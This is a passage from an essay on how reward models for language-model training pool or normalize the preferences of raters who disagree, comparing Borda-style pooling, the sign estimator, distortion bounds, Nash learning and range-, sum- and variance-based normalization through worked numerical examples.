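Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. But all of them assumed that one set of scores had generated the results. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three co-authors published a version close to the one above in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to reward models whose raters disagree.

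The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century proposed a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters never contradict themselves, x's Borda score is the average, across raters, of the share of responses each rater places below x. A rater who puts 90 percent of the responses below x contributes 0.9, whether x delights her or is only slightly better than the rest. The pooled model therefore puts Ana and Ben on a common scale, on which moving up one place in Ana's ranking counts as much as one place in Ben's.

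Halpern and colleagues describe the effect as favouring breadth of acceptance over depth of support. A response that nobody much objects to can outrank one that many people love and others hate. Critics of Borda's rule complain that this rewards blandness.

A real reward model cannot score each response independently, because it uses one set of parameters to score them all. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that compute a score as a weighted sum of a response's features. It proves that Bradley-Terry fitting can then rank response A below response B even when every rater prefers A, which an unrestricted fit would never do. This can happen because the weights have to suit all the comparisons at once, and the features that distinguish A from B may matter little to the overall fit. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not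 estimate how often they arise. The Borda ranking is therefore what a pooled model would produce under ideal conditions, and an actual reward model may fall short of it.

### A majority with little at stake

Recall the group in which 70 percent of raters are like Ana, with a gap of +1 in favour of x, and 30 percent are like Ben, with a gap of −4. With only two responses, the Borda ranking is a majority vote over labels. The share of labels for x is

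0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517,

so the pooled gap is ln(0.517/0.483), or about +0.07, and the model ranks x first. The average gap is still −0.5, so the impartial observer chooses y.

This population comes from a family of examples in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which shows that the pooled model picks the wrong response whenever the minority's gap is −M, M is at least 3, and the majority's share is between 70 percent and 1 − 1/M. Strengthening the minority's preference hardly changes the labels, because Ben already picks y almost every time.

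| Population | Labels for x | Pooled gap | Average gap | Observer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | 51.7% | +0.07 | −0.50 | y |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −400 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −119.30 | y |
| Everybody at +0.07 | 51.7% | +0.07 | +0.07 | x |

The first and last rows produce identical data but call for opposite choices. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the logistic function. If the probability of choosing x rose linearly with the gap, the average probability would determine the average gap. Because the function is curved, a population with mild preferences and one split between mild and strong preferences can give the same average probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

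A developer who had recorded which rater gave each label could fit Ana's and Ben's labels separately, average the two gaps and get −0.5. So, assuming equal noise, pooling the labels discarded the information needed to find the average gap. In practice, each rater may have labelled too few pairs to fit a separate model to each person.

Training can turn a pooled gap of 0.07 into a large difference in how often the model produces each response. In the standard procedure, the final probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(kr), where r is its score and k sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the original model produces x and y equally often. With k at 10, the trained model produces x about 66 percent of the time, and with k at 50 about 97 percent. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority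 verdict before fitting, which turns 51.7 percent into a clear win for x. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is known as Copeland's rule.

The pooled ranking of x and y can also depend on which other responses the raters saw. The raters might also see a response z that both types like less than y. Ana's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0 and −3, and Ben's are −4, 0 and −2.

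| Response | Average utility | Borda score, x and y only | Borda score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| y | 0 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| z | −2.7 | – | 0.17 |

Once z appears as often as the others, y moves ahead of x, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This happens because nearly everybody prefers y to z, whereas Ben's type usually prefers z to x. Here the change happens to make the model rank x and y as the observer does. If z made up less than about 8 percent of the responses drawn, x would stay ahead.

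A language model can easily generate many slightly different versions of the same answer, and the number of versions affects the scores of all the other answers. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that gives less weight to responses with more close neighbours, using a measure of closeness that the developer chooses. This makes the ranking more stable, but it doesn't change the share of labels for x against y, which is still 51.7 percent.

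### How strong preferences lose weight

Aouad and colleagues also describe the bias more generally, for utilities that are weighted sums of a response's features. Each rater has her own list of weights, b, and the developer wants the average list. Suppose that the feature differences between the two responses in a pair follow a bell curve. The pooled model's weights are then proportional to

the average over raters of v(b) × b,

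where v(b) is the average of σ(1 − σ) over the pairs that a rater with weights b might see. For a choice with probability σ, the quantity σ(1 − σ) is its variance. It is largest, at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to pick either response. For Ana, who picks x 73 percent of the time, it is 0.197, and for Ben, at 1.8 percent, it is 0.018. Pooling gives most weight to the raters who are least decided.

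Suppose half the raters care only about brevity, with a weight of 1, and the other half care only about warmth, with a weight of 4. Suppose also that the two features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average weight on warmth is four times the average weight on brevity, but the formula above gives a ratio of only about 1.8 in the pooled model. Raising the second group's weight to 40 would increase that ratio to only about 1.9.

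Aouad and colleagues conclude that in the limit the people who care most have no influence on the model, but their formula seems to support a milder conclusion. As a rater's weights grow, v(b) shrinks in inverse proportion to them, because fewer pairs are hard for her to decide between. The product v(b) × b therefore levels off above zero. The model stops responding to further increases in the strength of her preferences, but she keeps the influence she had, just as Ben's type cast 30 percent of the votes whether their gap was −4 or −400.

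Whether even this is a bias depends on the assumption we made at the start of the section. If Ben is a precise judge with a mild preference, then the average favours x and the pooled model was right to choose it. Aouad and colleagues touch on this when they describe the discounted raters as those who care most strongly "or have the most informed opinion". An observer who adds up utilities should give extra weight to someone who cares more, but not to someone who merely judges more reliably.

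The same doubt affects their goal of maximising average utility, which they justify by citing Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, while their utilities concern outcomes that are certain. The theorem would also need the utilities to be in comparable units, which their model provides by giving every rater the same noise.

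### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose changing how the fit penalises mistakes. The logistic loss grows with the size of a wrongly predicted gap, whereas their sign estimator penalises every disagreement between the model's ranking and a label equally. The developer picks the score function, among those she allows, whose rankings disagree with the fewest labels.

This recovers the ranking by average utility if disagreement among raters is symmetric. Symmetry means that, for any pair x and y, a rater's utility gap is as likely to be 2 above the average gap as 2 below it, and likewise for every other amount. If the average gap is zero, each rater who leans towards x is matched by one who leans equally far towards y, so the labels split evenly. Raising every rater's gap by the same amount makes each of them more likely to choose x, so x wins more than half the labels exactly when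 its average utility is higher. The bell-curve models of taste that economists use most often are symmetric in this way.

Suppose half the raters have a gap of +1 and half have −2. The deviations from the average of −0.5 are +1.5 and −1.5, and x gets 42.5 percent of the labels, so the majority of labels agrees with the average. But in the 70/30 population, 70 percent of raters deviate by +1.5 and 30 percent by −3.5. The sign estimator ranks x first because x gets 51.7 percent of the labels, which is the same mistake the usual method makes.

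The sign estimator can still improve on the usual method when there are more than two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in some populations the majority agrees with the average on every pair, but Borda scores give a different order. The sign estimator would order the responses correctly in these populations, because ranking responses by their averages contradicts the fewest labels.

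Aouad and colleagues tested the method on raters simulated from "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people based on each person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 200 of these twins, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the person would be to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs of answers from a data set that Anthropic collected. The researchers fitted a list of feature weights to each twin, treated the average list as the truth, and generated labels from the individual lists. They then measured the angle between the estimated weights and the true average, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation.

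| Spread of tastes | Angle, usual method | Angle, sign estimator | Wrong choices, usual method | Wrong choices, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Largest increase tested | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The personas' tastes were not symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption. It also did better than a method that tracks who gave each label and groups raters. An error of 41.6 degrees is still large, and the test could not have detected a problem with units, because the "true" utilities came from the personas' choice probabilities. The experiment therefore measures how well each method recovers average log-odds.

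Symmetry requires a common scale, since a deviation of +1.5 for Ana balances one of −1.5 for Ben only if both numbers are in the same units. Everyone's noise must also be equal on that scale. Suppose that, in the earlier population split between +1 and −2, the second group has a quarter of the noise we assumed. Its members would give the same labels with a gap of only −0.5. The average gap is then +0.25, so the observer prefers x, and the deviations are still symmetric, at +0.75 and −0.75. But x still has only 42.5 percent of the labels, so the sign estimator ranks y first.

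### How much a method can lose

No method can always find the best response, and distortion measures how bad a method's choice can be. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any response could achieve to the average utility of the response the method chooses. A method with a distortion of 1 would always choose the best response, while one with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half the possible average utility.

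Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for raters whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A rater prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the inverse temperature and is the same for all raters. At β = 5, a rater whose favourite response has utility 1 and whose least favourite has utility 0 chooses the favourite over the least favourite 99.3 percent of the time.

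Their proof replaces the curve with straight lines. Write A(x) for the average utility of x. At β = 5, the share of labels for x over y satisfies

0.493 A(x) − 1.25 A(y) ≤ p(x, y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 A(x) − 0.493 A(y).

The number 1.25 is the slope of the choice curve where the gap is zero, and 0.493 is its average slope between a gap of zero and a gap of 1. Because the bounds are linear in each rater's utilities, they also hold for the averages.

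Suppose a method chooses something that wins at least half the labels against the best response. Then p − ½ is at least zero, so the upper bound gives 1.25 A(chosen) ≥ 0.493 A(best). The best response is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as good as the chosen one. In general this ratio is

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The proof for Borda takes two steps because the Borda winner may lose to the best response head to head. The average Borda score is one half, so the winner scores at least one half, and a random rival is therefore on average at most 2.53 times as good as the winner. The winner also scores at least as high as the best response. Combining these two facts squares the ratio, so the best response is at most 6.42 times as good as the winner. Gölz and colleagues also prove that, for large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the best achievable.

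| Inverse temperature | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Oddly, the guarantees are better when raters are noisier. Noise keeps the comparisons within a narrow range where the logistic curve is almost straight, so vote shares track average utilities closely. But the shares are then all close to one half, so the developer needs more labels to measure them.

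No method can guarantee less than 2.53 at β = 5 if each rater labels only one pair. Suppose 2.5 percent of raters value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining raters value that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair of responses splits the labels evenly. The special response is about 2.5 times as good on average as any other, but the labels don't distinguish it from the others. With many responses, the developer would almost certainly choose a different one.

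These figures leave out the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Gölz and colleagues show that when the model must stay close, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c. The original model almost never produces c, so training under this constraint can in effect only favor one of two other responses, a and b. Their scores mostly reflect how each did against c, where b does slightly better because a tiny minority loves it. Training therefore favors b, even though a is far better on average.

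### Methods that use only who beats whom

A developer could use pairwise labels to choose responses by majority vote, without utilities, but majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank x above y above z, a third rank y above z above x, and a third rank z above x above y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one.

A maximal lottery avoids having to break the circle. It is a set of probabilities for producing each response, chosen so that no other set would win more than half the labels against it on average. In the example, it gives each response a probability of one third. When one response beats every other, the lottery always produces that response. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. The developer compares the language model's responses with those of other versions of the model, and adjusts the model until no alternative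 is preferred more than half the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that both methods achieve the lowest possible distortion, 2.53 at β = 5, even though neither assigns a utility to anything. They also prove that Nash learning keeps this guarantee when the trained model has to stay close to the original. If the guarantee's assumptions hold, this is a good reason for a developer who wants high average utility to prefer Nash learning to the usual method.

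Those assumptions supply the comparisons between people. Every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every rater has the same β. Together these fix how much of Ana's utility equals a unit of Ben's. In the 70/30 example, let β be 4, and suppose Ana values x at 0.25 and y at 0, while Ben values x at 0 and y at 1. Then x wins 51.7 percent of the labels, and both methods choose it. The average utility is 0.175 for x and 0.3 for y. The average for y is 1.71 times the average for x, which is within the guarantee of 2.07 for this β.

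If Ben has five times Ana's noise, his preference for y must be five times as strong to produce the same labels, and y is then 8.6 times as good as x. If he has an eighth of her noise, his preference is an eighth as strong, and x is the better choice. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the methods choose x each time, but the developer can claim to have come within a factor of 2.07 of the best average in only some of them.

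For the distortion guarantee to have a meaning, the developer also has to say what counts as zero for each rater, as well as how large the units are. Ranking by average utility doesn't require the zeros. Suppose Ana values x at 1 and y at 0.75, with Ben's utilities as before. Her gap between x and y is the same, and so are the labels, but the averages are now 0.7 and 0.825, so y is only 1.18 times as good as x. Adding a constant to one person's utilities changes the ratio between the averages but not their order.

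She could drop the guarantee and defend majority contests as a fair procedure. Each label counts once, as votes do in most elections, however much is at stake for the rater. That position is reasonable, but it differs from Harsanyi's because his observer would want to know how much Ben stood to lose.

### The observer's chances of being each rater

In a pooled fit, each rater's share of the labels corresponds to the observer's chance of being that rater. If Ana labels 400 pairs and Ben labels 100, the model's Borda scores are those of an observer with an 80 percent chance of being Ana. The observer has no chance of being anyone the developer did not recruit. Mongin let each observer choose her own probabilities, but here they result from recruitment and how quickly people work.

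These chances can decide the outcome. In the 70/30 example, x wins the pooled vote if raters like Ana supply more than 67.6 percent of the labels. If each rater like Ben labelled 12 percent more pairs than each rater like Ana, y would win. An observer who averages utilities would choose x only if her chance of being like Ana were above 80 percent. So when raters like Ana supply between 67.6 and 80 percent of the labels, the pooled model picks x although y has the higher average utility.

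Collecting the same number of labels from each rater wouldn't be enough to restore the observer's equal chances of being each of them. If Ana labelled only tax questions and Ben only film recommendations, each would supply half of the labels, but the observer would be certain to be Ana whenever the question was about tax.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that combines skewed recruitment with unequal stakes. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which deprives the minority of information they may need to afford college in order to spare the majority a small annoyance.

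The company could correct for its recruitment by giving more weight to labels from low-income customers, until each group's share of the total matched its share of all students. This would require a record of who gave each label, but no comparison of utilities. But if low-income students are also a minority of all students, they would still lose the vote. The company would then have to weigh a large benefit to a few students against a small annoyance to many.

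Raters can also increase their own influence by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda's rule gives them a reason to do so. In the example with three responses, y led x by 0.71 to 0.62. Raters like Ana prefer x and like z least, but they could cut y's score to 0.37 and put x first by labelling z better than y every time.

Correcting the weights also requires the developer to decide whom the observer might be. Studies of pooling mostly avoid this question by assuming that raters are random draws from the population that matters. In their simulation, for instance, Aouad and colleagues draw 4,000 users at random from their 200 personas and have each one label five pairs. A developer who recruits paid raters has to choose whether to weight them to resemble the society they come from, the people who use the model, or everyone its answers affect. The same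 labels could favour x for one of these groups and y for another.

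## Rules for putting raters on one scale

A developer who knows who gave each label, and has enough labels from each person, can fit separate scores for each rater and add them up instead of pooling the labels. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe one way to do this in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. A shared network turns each response into a list of features, each rater has her own weights on those features, and the developer combines the raters' scores into a single reward. But the sum depends on the unit used for each rater's scores, which the labels don't determine, so the developer needs a rule for choosing it.

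Suppose Ana and Ben have compared four new responses many times. With w set to 0 for both of them, their fitted scores are:

| Rater | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Ana picks x over w 98 percent of the time. Ben picks even his favourite, y, over w only 62 percent of the time, so he seems to care little which response he gets.

Let b be the number by which the developer multiplies Ben's scores before adding them to Ana's. The totals are then 4 for x, 2 + 0.5b for y and 3.6 + 0.35b for z. x wins if b is below about 1.14, y wins if b is above about 10.7, and z wins in between. Harsanyi's observer had to set the same exchange rate through her multipliers. The usual rules set b by equalizing some feature of the two raters' scores.

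| Rule | What the developer makes equal | b | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | noise scale | 1 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 3.95 | x |
| Unit range | distance from worst to best | 8 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.60 | z |
| Unit sum | total of all scores, counted from the worst | 11.3 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.79 | y |
| Unit variance | standard deviation | 7.2 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.39 | z |

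### Counting noticeable differences

If the developer adds the fitted scores without rescaling them, she adds each rater's utility divided by that rater's noise scale, uᵢ(x)/sᵢ. She therefore assumes that one unit of noise represents the same amount of well-being for every rater.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, trace this idea to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 measured utility in just-noticeable increments of pleasure and used the same unit for everyone. Psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that a person detects 75 percent of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model requires a utility gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. For Ana, x is therefore 3.6 noticeable steps above w, while for Ben, y is less than half a step above w. A threshold of 90 percent would double the step for both, so b would still be 1.

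Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a rule for rankings in 1952. Each person sorts the options into levels she can tell apart, and a move from one level to the next counts equally for everyone. Ng in 1975, and later Argenziano and Gilboa, derived weighted utilitarian sums that use just-noticeable differences to compare utilities between people.

The best argument for this rule is that it uses something we can observe, and that a difference too small for a person to notice can hardly affect how well their life goes. The rule gives more influence to people who notice finer differences. A copy-editor may see many steps between two drafts that look the same to a casual reader. If bad prose pains her, perhaps she should have more influence over the choice of draft. But her labels measure how well she can tell the drafts apart, not the steps of pleasure that Edgeworth was counting, and she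 may spot clumsy sentences without minding them.

Park and colleagues also use the same relation between score gaps and choice probabilities for every rater, which amounts to assuming a common noise scale. They limit the length of each rater's weight vector and keep every score between two fixed bounds. These limits cap any one rater's influence, much as the bounded scores of Poddar and colleagues do, but they don't make raters' influence equal.

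### Shared zeros and upper limits

Aouad and colleagues add a shared zero to the common noise scale. They assume that every rater gives utility 0 to an "outside option" o, which for a chatbot might be getting no answer at all. If rᵢ is rater i's fitted score, the developer uses rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(o). Ana's and Ben's scores already have this form if w is the outside option. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant from each rater's scores but does not determine b, so it cannot change which response has the highest average.

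It can matter if the developer combines the scores in another way. Park and colleagues consider a family of rules that value a response at

(1/α) ln(average over raters of e^(αrᵢ(x))).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the score of the rater who likes the response least. With α at −1, z wins with 1.01 to y's 0.99. If the developer adds 5 to all of Ben's scores, x wins instead, even though the addition doesn't change the probability of any label. Setting every rater's score for the outside option to zero rules out such additions.

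A shared zero is reasonable if the developer wants to know how much her product improves on having no product. It is less suitable for measuring how well off people are. If Ana can ask a colleague and Ben has nobody to ask, going without an answer is worse for Ben, and setting both at 0 hides this. With a negative α, the rule favours the person who gains least from getting an answer, who may be the better off of the two.

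Gölz and colleagues also set an upper limit by assuming that everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which they note is a weaker assumption than those in earlier work on distortion, such as unit range or unit sum. Those rules would stretch Ben's mild preferences to fill the scale, whereas the limit lets his utilities stay within a small part of it. They need some restriction because if one rater's utilities had no upper limit, no method could guarantee a fixed share of the best possible average utility.

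In their model, the fitted gap is β times the utility gap. Ana's scores span 4, so β must be at least 4. At β = 4, her utilities run from 0 to 1 and Ben's run from 0 to 0.125, which gives x a total of 1 and z a total of 0.9875. These totals are the raw sums divided by 4, so b is still 1. The limit prevents a fanatic from outweighing everyone else but lets people care by different amounts. However, the exchange rate comes from assuming that both raters have the same β. If their noise could differ, the limit alone would allow x, y or z to be best.

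### Range, sum and variance

The other three rules in the table rescale each rater's scores separately. Write minᵢ and maxᵢ for rater i's lowest and highest scores, and meanᵢ and sdᵢ for the mean and standard deviation of her scores. The rescaled score for response x is then

- unit range: (rᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)
- unit sum: (rᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (the sum of rᵢ(y) − minᵢ over all responses y)
- unit variance: (rᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ

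All three rules have an advantage over the raw sum: the developer doesn't have to assume that Ana and Ben are equally noisy. If Ben's noise scale doubled, his fitted scores would halve, but so would their range, sum and standard deviation, so his rescaled scores would stay the same. She still has to assume that each rater's noise is the same for every pair, and that the gaps in log-odds reflect how much that rater cares.

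Under unit range, the difference between a rater's favourite and least favourite responses counts equally for every rater. This gives Ben eight times the influence he has under the raw sum. The main defence of the rule comes from the literature on relative utilitarianism.

Unit sum gives each rater the same total to divide among the responses. Gölz and colleagues cite a voting model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person casts one vote at random, and the chance that she votes for a response equals her utility for it. Ana would vote for x 42 percent of the time, and Ben would vote for y 59 percent of the time. The expected number of votes for each response is its unit-sum total, so y wins by 0.80 to 0.79. The model is a good defence of unit sum if one thinks of influence as a vote that people may split.

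But duplicates can change the rule's ranking. Suppose the language model produces a second response that both raters like exactly as much as y. Ana's total rises from 9.6 to 11.6 and Ben's from 0.85 to 1.35, so b falls from 11.3 to 8.6, and z now ranks above both responses. The developer also has to subtract each rater's lowest score, because the zero of a fitted score is arbitrary. If the developer skipped this step and Ben's scores happened to be 1 point higher, b would be about 2 and z would win.

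Unit-variance scores are also called z-scores. The annual WMT competition in machine translation has used them to correct for raters who are stricter than others or use more of the scale. This makes sense when the raters are trying to measure the same thing. If two translators each score a large random sample of the same systems' output, the true quality of the two samples should have about the same mean and spread, so any difference between the translators' scores probably comes from how they use the scale. Ana and Ben, however, are reporting their own preferences, so Ben's scores may have a smaller spread because he cares less.

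Unit variance can also be defended without assuming a common truth. The average squared gap between a rater's utilities for two randomly drawn responses is twice the variance, so the rule makes this average the same for every rater. In this sense, each rater has an equal say over a typical pair.

These versions of equality favour different people. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, one rater likes a single response and is indifferent among the other 99, while a second likes 50 equally and dislikes the other 50 equally. Under unit range, the gap between a liked and a disliked response is 1 for both raters. Under unit variance it is about 10 for the first rater and 2 for the second, and under unit sum it is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. A developer who wants to protect people with one rare but important request might prefer unit sum, but it would also give someone who is simply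 hard to please fifty times as much weight as the second rater.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the sum of unit-range utilities relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark build it on VNM utilities and write Φᵢ(p) for person i's utility from a lottery p, with her worst outcome set at 0 and her best at 1. Her strength of preference for p over another lottery q is Φᵢ(p) − Φᵢ(q). This difference is the increase in her chance of getting her best outcome that she would value as much as the change from q to p.

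They start from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and also assume that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which she has a preference but everybody else is indifferent. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the Φᵢ, with unique positive weights. To fix the weights, they add an impartiality axiom, which requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and everybody else is indifferent.

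As an example, suppose the fitted scores are VNM utilities. Ana's unit-range utilities for w, x, y and z are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and Ben's are 0, 0, 1 and 0.7. Compare x for certain with a lottery that gives y with probability 2/3 and w with probability 1/3. Ana values x at 1 and the lottery at 1/3, while Ben values x at 0 and the lottery at 2/3. Their preferences are opposed and both have strength 2/3, so the axiom requires society to be indifferent. If Ana's weight is A and Ben's is B, then (2/3)A = (2/3)B, so the weights are equal. The same argument applies to any other two people.

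The theorem requires more responses than raters. It assumes that, for each rater, there is a pair of lotteries between which she has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Lotteries over m responses can differ in only m − 1 independent ways, so this condition can hold for at most m − 1 raters. With four responses, it fails for any group of more than three raters. It also fails whenever two raters have exactly the same preferences. A developer with thousands of raters could still use the rule, but other rules may then satisfy the axioms too.

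Other axioms lead to the same rule. In an earlier version, from 1998, Edi Karni assumed that people are equally well off when each has her best outcome, when each has her worst, and when each faces the same gamble between the two. These assumptions compare levels of well-being, and, as Harsanyi's argument from levels to differences showed, matching two people's levels at two points fixes the ratio between their units. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens reached relative utilitarianism in 1999 by weakening Arrow's conditions and applying them to lotteries. Where Arrow required that no irrelevant option make a difference, they required this only of redundant options, which everybody regards as equivalent to some lottery over the options already there. The copy of y was redundant in this sense, so adding it could change the result under unit sum but not under unit range.

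None of these results measures how much Ana and Ben stand to gain. Karni and Weymark say that they are making a normative judgement, and that the rule treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow Lionel Robbins, the critic of interpersonal comparisons, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity rests on ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration.

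They also ask why strength of preference should be measured by a difference in probabilities rather than by the square root or cube of that difference. They answer that the probability scale is natural, that it makes the utility of a lottery easy to calculate, and that it ensures that two people's claims that balance will still balance if the same claims arise with a lower probability. Karni and Weymark call all three arguments contentious, which seems right, although the last has some force for anyone who already accepts expected utility as a guide to social choices.

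### A fifth response

Now suppose the language model produces a fifth response, v. Ana scores it 0, the same as w, but Ben finds it insulting and scores it −3.5. Nobody would choose v, and neither rater has changed their mind about the other four.

| Rule | b without v | Winner without v | b with v | Winner with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Unit range | 8 | z | 1 | x |
| Unit sum | 11.3 | y | 0.65 | x |
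| Unit variance | 7.2 | z | 1.14 | x |

Ben's scores now run from −3.5 to 0.5, a range of 4, the same as Ana's. Under unit range, x gets 1.875 and z gets 1.8625. Adding a response that Ben hates has switched the winner under all three rescaling rules to x, which he likes less than either y or z. Under unit variance, x leads z by only about 0.001.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding an alternative can reverse a social ranking in this way, and they compare relative utilitarianism to Borda's rule on this point. The problem is not limited to these three formulas. Each gives the same result whatever multiplier and constant we apply to one person's scores, so each uses cardinal utility without comparing people. Arrow's theorem therefore still applies, and these rules break its requirement that we judge each pair of alternatives only by people's preferences over that pair.

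Multiplying utilities instead of adding them does not avoid the difficulty either. Park and colleagues mention that Zhong and colleagues considered John Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies together each person's gain over her worst outcome. Without v, the products are 0 for x, 1 for y and 1.26 for z, so z wins. Multiplying Ben's scores by any positive number would not change the winner. With v, Ben's gains are all 3.5 larger, so the products become 14 for x, 8 for y and 13.86 for z, and x wins again.

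Whoever chooses the set of responses therefore partly controls b. A developer could accidentally reduce a group's influence by including responses that offend its members. To prevent this, she could fix in advance one large set of responses covering many prompts, and measure everybody's range on that set. She would need the comparisons across prompts described earlier.

A larger set also makes unit range more plausible. Assuming that Ana and Ben have equal stakes is less odd for everything a language model might do for them than for four answers to one question. However, the range then depends on extreme cases. If Ben had scored v at −35, b would have been about 0.11, and his strong dislike of that one answer would have left his preferences about ordinary answers with almost no weight.

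### Estimating well-being or sharing influence

A developer might adopt unit range because she thinks it gives the best available estimate of people's gains and losses, or because she wants everyone to have equal influence. She would need different evidence to support each reason.

The unit-range rule can be defended as an estimate when the observer doesn't know the raters' true ranges of well-being. Suppose she expects every rater's range to be the same amount R, whatever their labels look like. Since expected values add, the expected total well-being from a response is R times the sum of its unit-range scores. Choosing the response with the highest sum therefore maximises expected total well-being, even if the true ranges differ.

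The weak point is "whatever their labels look like". Ben's range of 0.5 is some evidence that he cares less than Ana, whose range is 4, though it may also mean that he answers less consistently. b should be 1 if the whole difference comes from how much they care, and 8 if they care equally and it all comes from noise. The choice modellers who attribute much apparent variation in taste to noise would favour a value nearer to 8. In most cases a sensible estimate would lie between 1 and 8, and z wins for every b from 1.14 to 8. A developer who can't tell noise from indifference therefore has a reason to choose z that doesn't depend on accepting any one of the rules. She won't always have such a reason, but she can always check how far b can move before the winner changes.

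Normalization also magnifies errors in the data. If Ben were indifferent among the four responses, his range would be 0 and the formula would divide by 0. Karni and Weymark's assumptions exclude such people. With finite data, though, his fitted scores would differ slightly by chance, because 100 labels on one pair give a log-odds estimate with a standard error of about 0.2. Scaling his range to 1 would stretch those differences until they counted as much as Ana's strong preferences.

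The other reason for normalizing is to treat raters like voters, as in the defence of majority contests. This requires no claim about how much anyone gains. Karni and Weymark take a related view, on which differences in people's capacity for well-being have no moral significance. This position is attractive when the raters are members of a public whom the developer has no authority to rank. Normalizing also prevents raters from gaining influence by multiplying all their scores by ten.

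But the wish for equal influence doesn't determine which rule she should use, since range, total and variance are all candidates and here they give different results. It also doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under unit range without v, z beats y by 1.60 to 1.50. Ben prefers y, and he can get it by answering as if z were worth less than 0.6 on his scale instead of 0.7.

The more serious objection is that giving raters equal influence ignores real differences in how much they have at stake. When there are only two responses, each rater's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0 under unit range and unit sum, or 1 and −1 under unit variance, so all three rules reduce to a majority vote. The low-income students in the college chatbot example would lose, as they did in the pooled model. A developer who accepts this outcome for the sake of equality is no longer trying to maximise average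 well-being.

### Rating scales

Asking raters for scores instead of choices might seem to solve the problem, because a score appears to show how much someone likes a response. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* examined this practice in 2022, when most evaluators ranked systems by their average scores.

Averaging ratings requires equal steps, so that moving from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as moving from 4 to 5. The paper cites a survey of 38 studies that used such scales, of which 31 treated the steps as equal and only one gave a justification. Even when a rater does perceive equal steps, rounding can reverse her preference. Suppose she rounds up to the next whole number. One system always writes stories worth 2.9 to her, and another writes stories worth 1.1 half the time and 4.1 the other half. The first system has the higher true average (2.9 versus 2.6) but the lower average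 rating (3 versus 3.5).

Adding up different people's ratings requires more, since raters may use different parts of a shared scale, and the paper warns that z-scores will not necessarily correct this. It draws on Craig Boutilier's 2003 result that utilities can be averaged across people if everyone agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst, and assigns the same two numbers to them. For translation, the paper suggests that showing every rater a correct and an incorrect reference translation could come close to meeting this condition. Stories and open-ended conversation have no single best response to show.

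Reference texts would help raters use the scale consistently, but they don't show that the distance between the two references matters equally to everyone. Ana and Ben could agree that one translation is perfect and another useless, and both score them 100 and 0, even though Ben needs the translation for a court hearing and Ana is only curious. Boutilier's condition, unit range with common endpoints, needs the same moral or factual assumption.

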